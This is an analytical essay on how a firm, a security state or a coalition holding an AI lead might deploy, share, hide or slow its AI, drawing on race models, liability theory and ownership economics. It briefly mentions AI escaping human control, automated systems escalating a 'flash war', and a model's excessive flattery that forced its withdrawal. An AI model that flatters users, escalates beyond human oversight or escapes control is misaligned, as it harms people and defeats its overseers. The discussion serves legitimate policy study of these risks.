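# How a profit-seeking firm, a security state and a coalition would each use an AI lead

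## Firms, security states and coalitions as holders of an AI lead

An AI lead is the gap in capability between one developer's best AI and that of its nearest rival. People measure it by how many months the rival would need to catch up, or by comparing abilities, such as the length of the longest task each system can finish on its own. A handful of US companies have led the building of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A security state, meaning a national government that acts through its military, intelligence and export-control bodies, could also hold a large lead. So could a coalition, in which several governments, with or without companies, control an AI project under a shared agreement. Any of these holders would have to decide whether to sell its AI, use it militarily, share it, hide it or slow down.

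The largest kind of AI lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which lets its holder get its way against all rivals combined. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sets a stricter test, requiring advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research group Forethought, adopts Bostrom's test. A decisive strategic advantage is especially hard for a firm to gain. Even a firm far ahead of every other firm can fall short, because its rivals include its own government, which has police and an army.

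### How a lead of months could grow

Technological leads usually shrink, because rivals copy, invest and steal. An AI lead might instead grow, because AI can do AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the argument made by supporters of this view. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the pace of progress depends on how good the best available AI is at research, and no longer on the supply of human experts. The developer with the better AI then improves faster, so its lead grows at an increasing rate. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

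If every developer speeds up equally, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger lead in abilities. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the length of task that models can reliably complete is doubling about every four months, down from every seven. At that pace, a developer six months behind would face a rival whose AI handles tasks about 2.8 times as long as its own can, compared with 1.8 times at the old pace. If only the leader speeds up, because it uses its best model in its own laboratories and nobody else has it, the lead in months grows too. If the leader moves at twice the follower's pace for a year, a three-month lead becomes a fifteen-month lead, measured at the follower's pace.

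In the autumn of 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. Over 11 weeks, METR's team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. In the example above, a factor of 1.1 would stretch the three-month lead to a little over four months, and a factor of 2.9 would stretch it to about 26. Both figures assume that the rival continues at its old pace, and if rivals have sped up as much as Anthropic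 has, nobody's lead in months has widened.

Other parts of the work also limit the pace. Under Amdahl's law, if AI did 80% of a laboratory's work instantly, the remaining 20% would still hold the laboratory to five times its old speed. Anthropic reports running into this problem. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and human review of that code had become a new bottleneck. Chips and electricity could be the next bottlenecks.

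Sceptics doubt that any single project could out-innovate everyone else put together. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* states their case before answering it: sudden jumps in technology are rare, trade and theft spread what the leader knows, and weaker parties band together against the front-runner. The economist Tobias Sytsma of RAND, a US policy research organisation, treats the matter as an open question about feedback. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leading and a following economy, with the gap in income per person between them given by

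income gap = α × capital gap + (1 − α) × (quality gap + deployment gap)

where each gap is a difference in logarithms and α is capital's share of output. "Quality" is how productive the technology is, and "deployment" is how widely the economy uses AI. In simulations over a wide range of assumptions, leads either fade as technology spreads or, when the feedback between use, investment and improvement is strong enough, compound into dominance. Self-improving AI can cause the second outcome, but so can ordinary reinvestment of profits. The equation has a consequence for anyone tempted to hide a lead: an AI that hardly anyone uses adds to the quality gap and almost nothing to the deployment gap. Secrecy therefore has an economic price, though a military advantage might not need wide use at all.

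An economic lead, however large, may not settle a contest between nuclear powers. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) would not give any state a reliable disarming strike. The attacker could never test such a strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements and cut its systems off from networks. If Fearon is right, a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival is much harder to reach than an overwhelming lead in software. People might also lose control of such an AI, a possibility that Amadori and colleagues treat as a separate doctrine. It would then matter much less who built the AI, except that some owners may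 be more likely than others to let this happen.

### What each owner wants and whom it must satisfy

A firm aims to deploy AI commercially and capture the market. It profits from a lead by selling what rivals cannot yet match, and its managers have to keep shareholders, customers and staff content. Staff can push for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Its directors have legal room to do this because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders'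 returns against a stated public purpose. The claim is still a chief executive's favourable account of his own company. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do.

These pressures may also weaken as the lead grows. Staff have less influence over a company when its AI can do their jobs, as do investors when it no longer needs their money. Forethought warns that a chief executive with a powerful enough AI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

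A security state wants military and intelligence advantage. It must satisfy political and military leaders, who will care much more about what the project does to rival states than about revenue. Amadori and colleagues collect uses suggested by supporters of a race, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms and much better missile defence. A state with a decisive lead could shut down other countries' AI programmes by threat or by force. It could also offer its rivals a deal. Aschenbrenner describes one in which the winner promises not to interfere in their affairs and shares the peaceful benefits, and the rivals accept limits on building such AI themselves. Sytsma's distinction between the capacity to dominate and the political intent to do so applies here.

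Members of a coalition negotiate shares of the benefits, and each government must expect to gain enough to stay. Much of the design work therefore concerns votes and payouts. Forethought proposes weighted votes, because under one country, one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. It wants the weights fixed, because a member might otherwise gain votes by increasing its population, including its digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with a set date for renegotiation, as at the satellite consortium Intelsat. Countries outside the coalition would also get large benefits, partly because a frightened outsider might steal the model, skimp on safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought describes its note as work in progress, and the recommendations apply only to a scenario in which the first AGI project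 turns into a world government.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely of the three to reach that kind of power, since its government can watch it and take it over when the stakes become clear. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the same point years earlier in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He argued that an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. A single state has no government above it, but other states can threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make chips. A coalition that includes the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop than either a firm or a single state, which is a reason to care about who controls the coalition.

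### Four questions to ask of each owner

**Which owner is likelier to deploy recklessly?** Deployment is reckless when the owner knew of a serious danger, or could easily have found it, and went ahead without dealing with it. Whether an accident followed does not prove the point either way. Shortened tests, overruled warnings and waived rules would be better evidence. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, reasons this way about outside testing of new models, which used to last months in some cases and had shrunk to days or weeks by 2025. Better procedures could explain part of that change, but they should also have let fewer easily found faults reach the public. Faults kept getting through, including flattery so excessive that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o.

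Besides releasing a model publicly, a developer can use it for its own work before or without releasing it, which is called internal deployment, and a state can put it into weapons or intelligence work. These uses can go wrong without the users, journalists and courts who would see a public release fail. Military failures can also happen very quickly. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides escalate before any human understands what is happening. Counting only public releases would make every security state look careful, because security states have little reason to release anything.

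**Which owner is more likely to share the gains?** The gains include money, access to the AI and a say over its use. A low price is some evidence of sharing, because customers often get more from a product than they pay for it, but the seller can raise the price next year. A binding rule about who receives what is stronger evidence. Pledges about the far future are the weakest. As Forethought observes, a project far enough ahead could hand power back to others, for example by publishing its models, but the choice would be its own.

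**Which owner is more likely to keep the lead secret?** A developer can restrict access to a model without hiding that it exists. In a restricted release, only chosen users get the model, though the public may know all about it. A developer might also admit that a model exists but conceal how good it is or how it was made. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the acceleration of the company's AI R&D, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival government can bargain over a model that it knows about but cannot use. If it suspects that a model is being hidden, it may assume the worst. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that opens with her paper, regards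 this kind of uncertainty as more destabilizing than the AI itself.

**Which owner is likelier to hold back for safety?** Answering this requires cases in which an owner, for safety reasons, delayed or limited something it was able to do and lost money, time or advantage as a result. Waiting for chips does not qualify, nor does an offer to stop if everyone else stops, although such an offer can be sincere. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and warns that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". In September, Amodei (2026) went a step further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, whatever its competitors did. Such evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify but do not by themselves slow anything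 down.

### Mixed cases and the final say

Real projects seldom fit one type. A firm can hold a model under state orders, as with the US government's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. A state can buy its AI from firms, which is how Brundage expects most agencies with frontier systems to get them. A coalition can run its project through a company whose managers make the daily decisions. Legal title is a poor guide in all these cases, so "owner" here means whoever has the final say over how the leading AI is used, the party that would win a disagreement about it. If a company wants to release a model, a ministry forbids it and the model stays unreleased, the ministry was the owner for that decision, regardless of who holds the company's shares. The company may still be the owner for decisions about prices or research plans.

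The test can also show that a government has less control than it appears to, as when companies police themselves and so keep the final say. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

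There are five kinds of evidence on the four questions. Formal theory gives clear answers, but they depend on its assumptions. The owners' documents record what they want others to believe, which may differ from what they would do. Historical cases involve real decisions with real stakes, but there are few of them, and none involves a technology that helps to improve itself. Conduct with advanced AI up to December 2026 is the closest match, but it covers a short period and much of it was not public. War games and surveys can present people with the exact situation, but participants will not face the consequences of their answers.

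## Race models: how rivalry and the size of a lead affect caution

Most formal work on AI races uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It deals mainly with two of the four questions, reckless deployment and holding back for safety. The players are usually just "teams" or "countries" with some lead and some dislike of losing. To apply the results to a firm, a security state or a coalition, one has to decide how large a lead each has and how much each dislikes losing.

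### A race in which precautions cost speed

Much of this work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

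A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

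Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. Gain and loss balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They take more when µ is large, because skipping precautions makes little difference in a race that skill decides.

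The authors also work out the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

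Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or a leader that can see a rival close behind, has a particular reason to cut corners. Extra teams raise the risk in every case shown here, but they can lower it when capability matters more than in these cases (a larger µ) and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

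### Two teams that know each other's strength

The case of two teams with known capabilities shows most directly what a lead is worth. Let Δ be the leader's capability minus the follower's, and s the leader's safety. To overtake, the follower has to make up its whole deficit by skipping precautions, so its own safety must fall just below s − Δ. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, the chance that its hasty AI works. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes unless

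s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the follower from overtaking. This level is s = Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is the lead and e is the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 0.8. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. Complete safety requires a lead at least as large as the enmity.

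These leads are measured in units of safety, not months. A follower could cancel a lead of 0.2 by giving up 20 percentage points of safety. A six-month lead might be large or small, depending on how much time a developer saves by skipping tests.

Every team in the model has the same enmity, but the e in this condition is the follower's. If the follower is hostile enough, even a leader that would not much mind losing must cut its precautions or let the follower win. To predict an owner's caution, it helps to know who its closest rival is as well as what the owner wants.

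The leader's caution also depends on how large it thinks its lead is. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that the project had been incautious largely because it misjudged German and Soviet progress. For example, the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first bomb test. In the formula, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with e = 1, but believes it is only 0.05 ahead, chooses a safety of 0.05. This is consistent with the table, where ignorance is the safest condition, because the ignorant teams in the model guess correctly on average, whereas the wartime assessments overstated how close the rival was.

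### Which owner has the larger lead and the more hostile rivals

A firm that loses an AI race to another firm loses money, while a state may fear for its survival, which suggests that enmity is lower between firms than between states. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would also pause, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that. This exchange, which *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes as its starting point, is weak evidence of low enmity, because someone who hates losing to a rival could still want a pause out of fear of disaster.

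Commercial stakes can also be high enough to affect caution. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories and assumes that the winner gets four times what each loser keeps. On the scale used above, a disaster is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, so losing is worth 0.25 and enmity is 0.75. A firm's lead over other firms is likely to be short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

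Public statements point to high enmity between the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They conclude, however, that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If the US is ahead, China's enmity is the one that limits American caution, so this conclusion is better news than the American rhetoric suggests. They also warn that talk of a race could start one.

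Company leaders share some of the state's hostility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that both Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, say a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. A US firm may therefore have moderate enmity towards a rival in San Francisco and much more towards a laboratory in China. Enmity also varies between states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) think Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to overtake the US in building a new weapon, while Russia might.

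A coalition turns some competitors into members and can pool their chips and researchers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a US-led project with allied governments and companies would have a clearer lead over its adversaries than a national project, and so less reason to hurry. Other states might respond to a national project by racing. The allied project would guard its secrets less well than a national one, though better than a company, and every theft would shorten the lead. These are the untested judgements of one proposal.

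Governments can also try to reduce the rivalry without merging their projects. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. If the rewards of being first are high, the pact prevents a race only when the gap between leader and laggard is the right size.

On this evidence, a firm probably has the shortest lead, and a security state probably faces the most hostile pursuer. In theory, a coalition looks the most cautious of the three, as long as forming it does not frighten the countries left out.

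### When more safety research or a longer lead backfires

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead always makes a leader with a known rival more cautious, up to the point of complete safety. Stafford and colleagues find exceptions by letting two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides.

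In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if the risk of disaster from each use is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use only the weaker version. If researchers reduced the risk from 21% to 16%, each use would be safer, but both states would now use the most powerful version, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Economists call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who would have used the most powerful version anyway.

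Gan finds a milder version of this effect among firms. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories shift more computing power into making their AI more capable, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

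A moderate lead can also be more dangerous than a tie. Stafford and colleagues describe a laggard that has some chance of winning if it deploys at once, and is hostile enough to accept the risk. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard falls so far behind that even a risky deployment would probably fail, it gives up, and the overall risk is often at its lowest. More enmity never reduces the risk in this model. For a security state, the worst position may be a moderate lead over a hostile rival that already has usable AI.

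Some recent models let competitors watch and respond to each other, which changes the finding about information. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two profit-seeking firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both are in danger whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, the leader stops a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits until safety research or the other firm catches up. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Firms that care only about profit can therefore sustain a pause, but concealment makes this harder, because a firm that can improve its AI in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In their *Racing to Ruin*, if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain.

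This contradicts what the table might suggest, that competitors are safer knowing less. Teams in the older model choose their precautions once and cannot reward a rival for slowing down. Real developers make many such choices, so the newer result seems a better guide to how secrecy affects safety.

*Racing to Ruin* also compares two firms with a monopolist, which is the closest these models come to an owner whose lead no rival can close. The monopolist stops advancing when another small step would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. Two rival firms never stop earlier than that, and often stop later. A monopolist is therefore at least as cautious as two rivals, but it will still accept a good deal of risk if it expects large profits.

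Gan estimates how rivalry affects the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe during that period. With three competing laboratories, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two, it lasts nearly 28 months and the chance is 53%. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three laboratories, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less. Gan expects the accord that six companies signed in September to leave the race as fast as before, because it sets no limit on speed.

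In the same model, if every laboratory immediately published its findings about capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that real publications are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### RAND's choice between haste and care

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a model they call mathematically neutral, meant to be usable by people who disagree about the dangers. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than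 one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which both accelerating and neither accelerating are stable outcomes.

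Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If accelerating takes 10 off a country's payoff, both countries accelerate and expect 60 each, though each would have expected 70 if both had held back. If it takes off 15, neither country has a reason to accelerate as long as it trusts the other to hold back. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

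They also model a race over many rounds, with probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is what a country earns each round when both are careful, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. In the example with a cost of 10, the second bracket equals 2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development must pay only about 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must pay 2 more. Restraint is therefore harder to keep when AGI is close, unless the countries fear the dangers more than they value being first.

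The model may overstate the benefit of matching a rival's haste because it assumes that both countries face the full danger as soon as one accelerates. The second country therefore adds no danger by accelerating too, and it gains nothing by staying cautious. The paper acknowledges that the game would change if two hasty projects were more dangerous than one. The model also treats the countries as identical, so neither begins with a lead.

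### One Western project or several

In 2024 some US policy thinkers proposed merging Western AGI development into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the idea. The case for merging is that the project would combine the computing power of all the Western projects, move faster and increase its lead over China. It could later use some of that lead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be most valuable. Racing within the West would also end, except for rivalry between teams inside the project.

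The main objection to merging the US projects is that China would respond. It might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, and try harder to steal the US model. It might also try to slow the US, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged US project could also be slow because it would probably have more bureaucracy and less innovation. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

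In the formula from the two-team race, a merger's effect on safety depends heavily on how China responds. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. A merger that raised the lead to 0.3 would raise safety to 0.6. If it also raised China's enmity to 0.75, safety would fall back to 0.4. If China then sped up enough to bring the lead back to 0.2, safety would be 0.27, lower than before the merger.

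Forethought finds the overall effect of merging very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly by putting too much power in one place. It also thinks merging would probably intensify racing between the US and China. Separate companies, by contrast, might compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and exposing one another's faults, and regulation could restrain the worst of their racing.

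The note lists reasons this could be wrong. China may lack the chips to respond, or regulation may fail to slow the companies. It may also be impossible to secure several projects at once, since a thief needs to break into only the weakest. The note puts the chance of doom from AI that escapes control below 10%. Someone who thinks that danger is much greater would place more value on the extra time for a pause, and might also worry that each project is another chance to build something uncontrollable.

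### Owners as numbers

None of these models includes boards of directors, defence ministries, treaties or limited liability, which caps what a firm's shareholders can lose in an accident. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices, so their model does not distinguish a firm from a state. The models can represent a coalition as a single player with a long lead, but then its members cannot quarrel or leave.

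The numbers are assumptions. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month period from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and then adjusts the value of being early until they choose that share. The results show how the parts of such a race would interact, but they are not estimates of how dangerous any real company is.

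Changing the inputs can reverse which owner is more cautious, and nobody has measured those inputs. If a firm and a coalition each face a rival whose enmity is 0.75, the firm chooses a safety of 0.13 with a lead of 0.1, and the coalition chooses 0.4 with a lead of 0.3. But if the firm's lead is 0.2 and its rival's enmity is 0.3, the firm chooses 0.67 and is the more cautious of the two.

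## Theories of ownership: who pays for an accident and who keeps the gains

Older theories from economics and philosophy describe differences between owners that matter even without a race: how much of an accident's cost the owner would pay, who controls the decisions that no contract covers, and how many parties can take a dangerous step on their own. The original work was about power stations, prisons and scientific secrets, so it needs some adapting to apply to AI.

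### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

A court can order a company to pay any sum, but the company can pay only what it owns plus whatever its insurance covers. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person has no more reason to prevent the accident than if it would do $30,000 of harm. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

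Let x be the cost of precautions, L the harm from an accident, y the owner's assets, and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. Society does best if the owner minimises x + p(x)L. If y is smaller than L, a risk-neutral owner that is liable for all the harm it causes minimises x + p(x)y, because it can't pay more than it has. It therefore takes too few precautions. It also takes on risky projects whose benefits are smaller than their full cost.

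The shortage of precautions is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if its precautions fell short of a legal standard. Meeting the standard removes the liability, so even a company that could not pay for the whole accident may find it worthwhile to comply. For AI, a court would have to know which precautions are adequate while developers are still working that out. A company that met the standard would also pay nothing for accidents that still happened, so it could deploy AI too often.

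### An illustrative deployment

Suppose, for illustration, that deploying a new AI would earn its owner $50 billion but have a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, four times the gain.

| Owner | Most it could lose | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | Deploys |
| State bearing a quarter of the harm | $5 trillion | $50 billion | Indifferent |
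| Coalition bearing 60% of the harm | $12 trillion | $120 billion | Holds back |

The firm would also pay too little for safety. Halving the risk would reduce the expected harm to everyone by $100 billion, but the firm would spend at most $5 billion on it.

These results depend on how much of the harm each owner bears, which legal form only roughly predicts. A small country that would bear 2% of the harm expects to lose $4 billion, less than the firm does. The firm's investors might lose more than their stake in it, since many also own shares in other companies that a catastrophe would ruin. But a firm that counted on a government rescue to save half its value would expect to lose only $5 billion.

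Trout (2025) calls the effect of such expected rescues "charity hazard" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout, who works for an AI insurer, also finds that a race for market share and overconfident founders make frontier AI companies less cautious. Market pressure works better against small risks and faulty products than against catastrophes that harm bystanders, so a firm might fix the faults its customers notice and still neglect the risk of a rare disaster.

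The state's decision is just as easy to change. If the AI were worth another $30 billion to its military, its gain would be $80 billion and it would deploy. A president who expected only a one-in-five chance of being in office when the disaster struck might count $10 billion of the expected loss, the same as the firm. Chief executives also leave their jobs, so they could discount the loss in the same way. Because governments are often immune from lawsuits, the state's $50 billion, which is harm to its own people and economy, affects the decision only if its leaders care about that harm or fear the voters. The rest of the harm falls on foreigners, who cannot vote there and may be unable to sue.

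A coalition might shift harm to outsiders, for example by running its riskiest systems in non-member countries. If that reduced its members' share of the harm from 60% to 20%, they would expect to lose $40 billion and would deploy. Members can also disagree about whether to deploy. A member that received 30% of the gain and bore 5% of the harm would expect to gain $15 billion and lose $10 billion, so it would vote to deploy even if the coalition as a whole expected a net loss.

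### Making a firm pay in advance

One remedy is compulsory insurance. In the example, an insurer that covered the whole $20 trillion would have to charge at least $200 billion, so the firm would not deploy. But insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer cannot see the company's precautions. In Shavell's nuclear example, an insurer may be unable to tell how well the operators are trained, and a fully insured company then has little reason to train them. Governments could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can shut out parties that should be allowed to take part. A requirement high enough to cover a $20 trillion loss would shut out every company in the world.

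No insurer could pay $20 trillion either. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. This insurer could not compensate the victims of the largest disasters, so it would be useful mainly for inspecting its members and charging careless ones more.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that when an accident is small enough for the company to pay for, courts add punitive damages for the risk of a related catastrophe. Weil explains in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research group, that nobody could enforce an award after a large enough catastrophe.

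In the example, the firm could not pay for $19 trillion of the harm, or $190 billion in expected terms. If a smaller warning accident had a 50% chance of happening, extra damages of $380 billion would make the firm take this unpaid harm into account. If the chance were 10%, the damages would have to be $1.9 trillion, more than the firm is worth. The method therefore works only if warning accidents are fairly common. Courts would also have to estimate how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe that had never happened, and these damages might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process.

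Shavell also considers safety regulation and criminal penalties. Regulation can work regardless of the company's wealth, but only as well as the regulator's knowledge allows. The threat of prison can influence managers who would otherwise risk only the company's money. Neither is likely to restrain a security state, which writes its own rules and controls the prosecutors.

### Private owners cut costs harder

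The second theory concerns decisions that a contract does not cover. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny compare a private contractor with a public manager who provides the same service. No contract can describe everything the government wants, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), while improvements are worth β(i). The manager keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in just what it costs, which is 1:

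| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | β′(i)/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ[c′(e) − b′(e)]/2 = 1 | λβ′(i)/2 = 1 |

A prime marks the effect of one more unit of effort, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how hard the public manager is to replace. The private owner cuts costs too much because it ignores b′(e), the damage to quality. It also improves quality too little because it has to bargain with the government over payment and gets only half the value. The public manager needs permission for every change, which prevents excessive cuts but leaves the manager with at most half the benefit of any good idea. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower.

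Governments have not ordered most frontier AI as a service, but Hart and colleagues point out that a regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, which makes the theory easier to apply. If the rules require some safety tests but cannot list every useful one, a firm saves money by skipping the rest. It also has more reason than a state laboratory to invent better safety methods that customers will pay for. Hart and colleagues assume that cutting costs always saves at least as much as the harm it causes. With a catastrophic risk, however, skipping a $1 billion test might add $10 billion of expected harm. A government acting for the public would run the test, while a private owner would skip it unless someone paid for it, so dropping the assumption strengthens the case for public ownership.

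The paper's evidence comes from prisons and is thin. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the contract specified what types of workers to hire, but the company still hired former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The government agency in charge had also failed to enforce parts of the contract.

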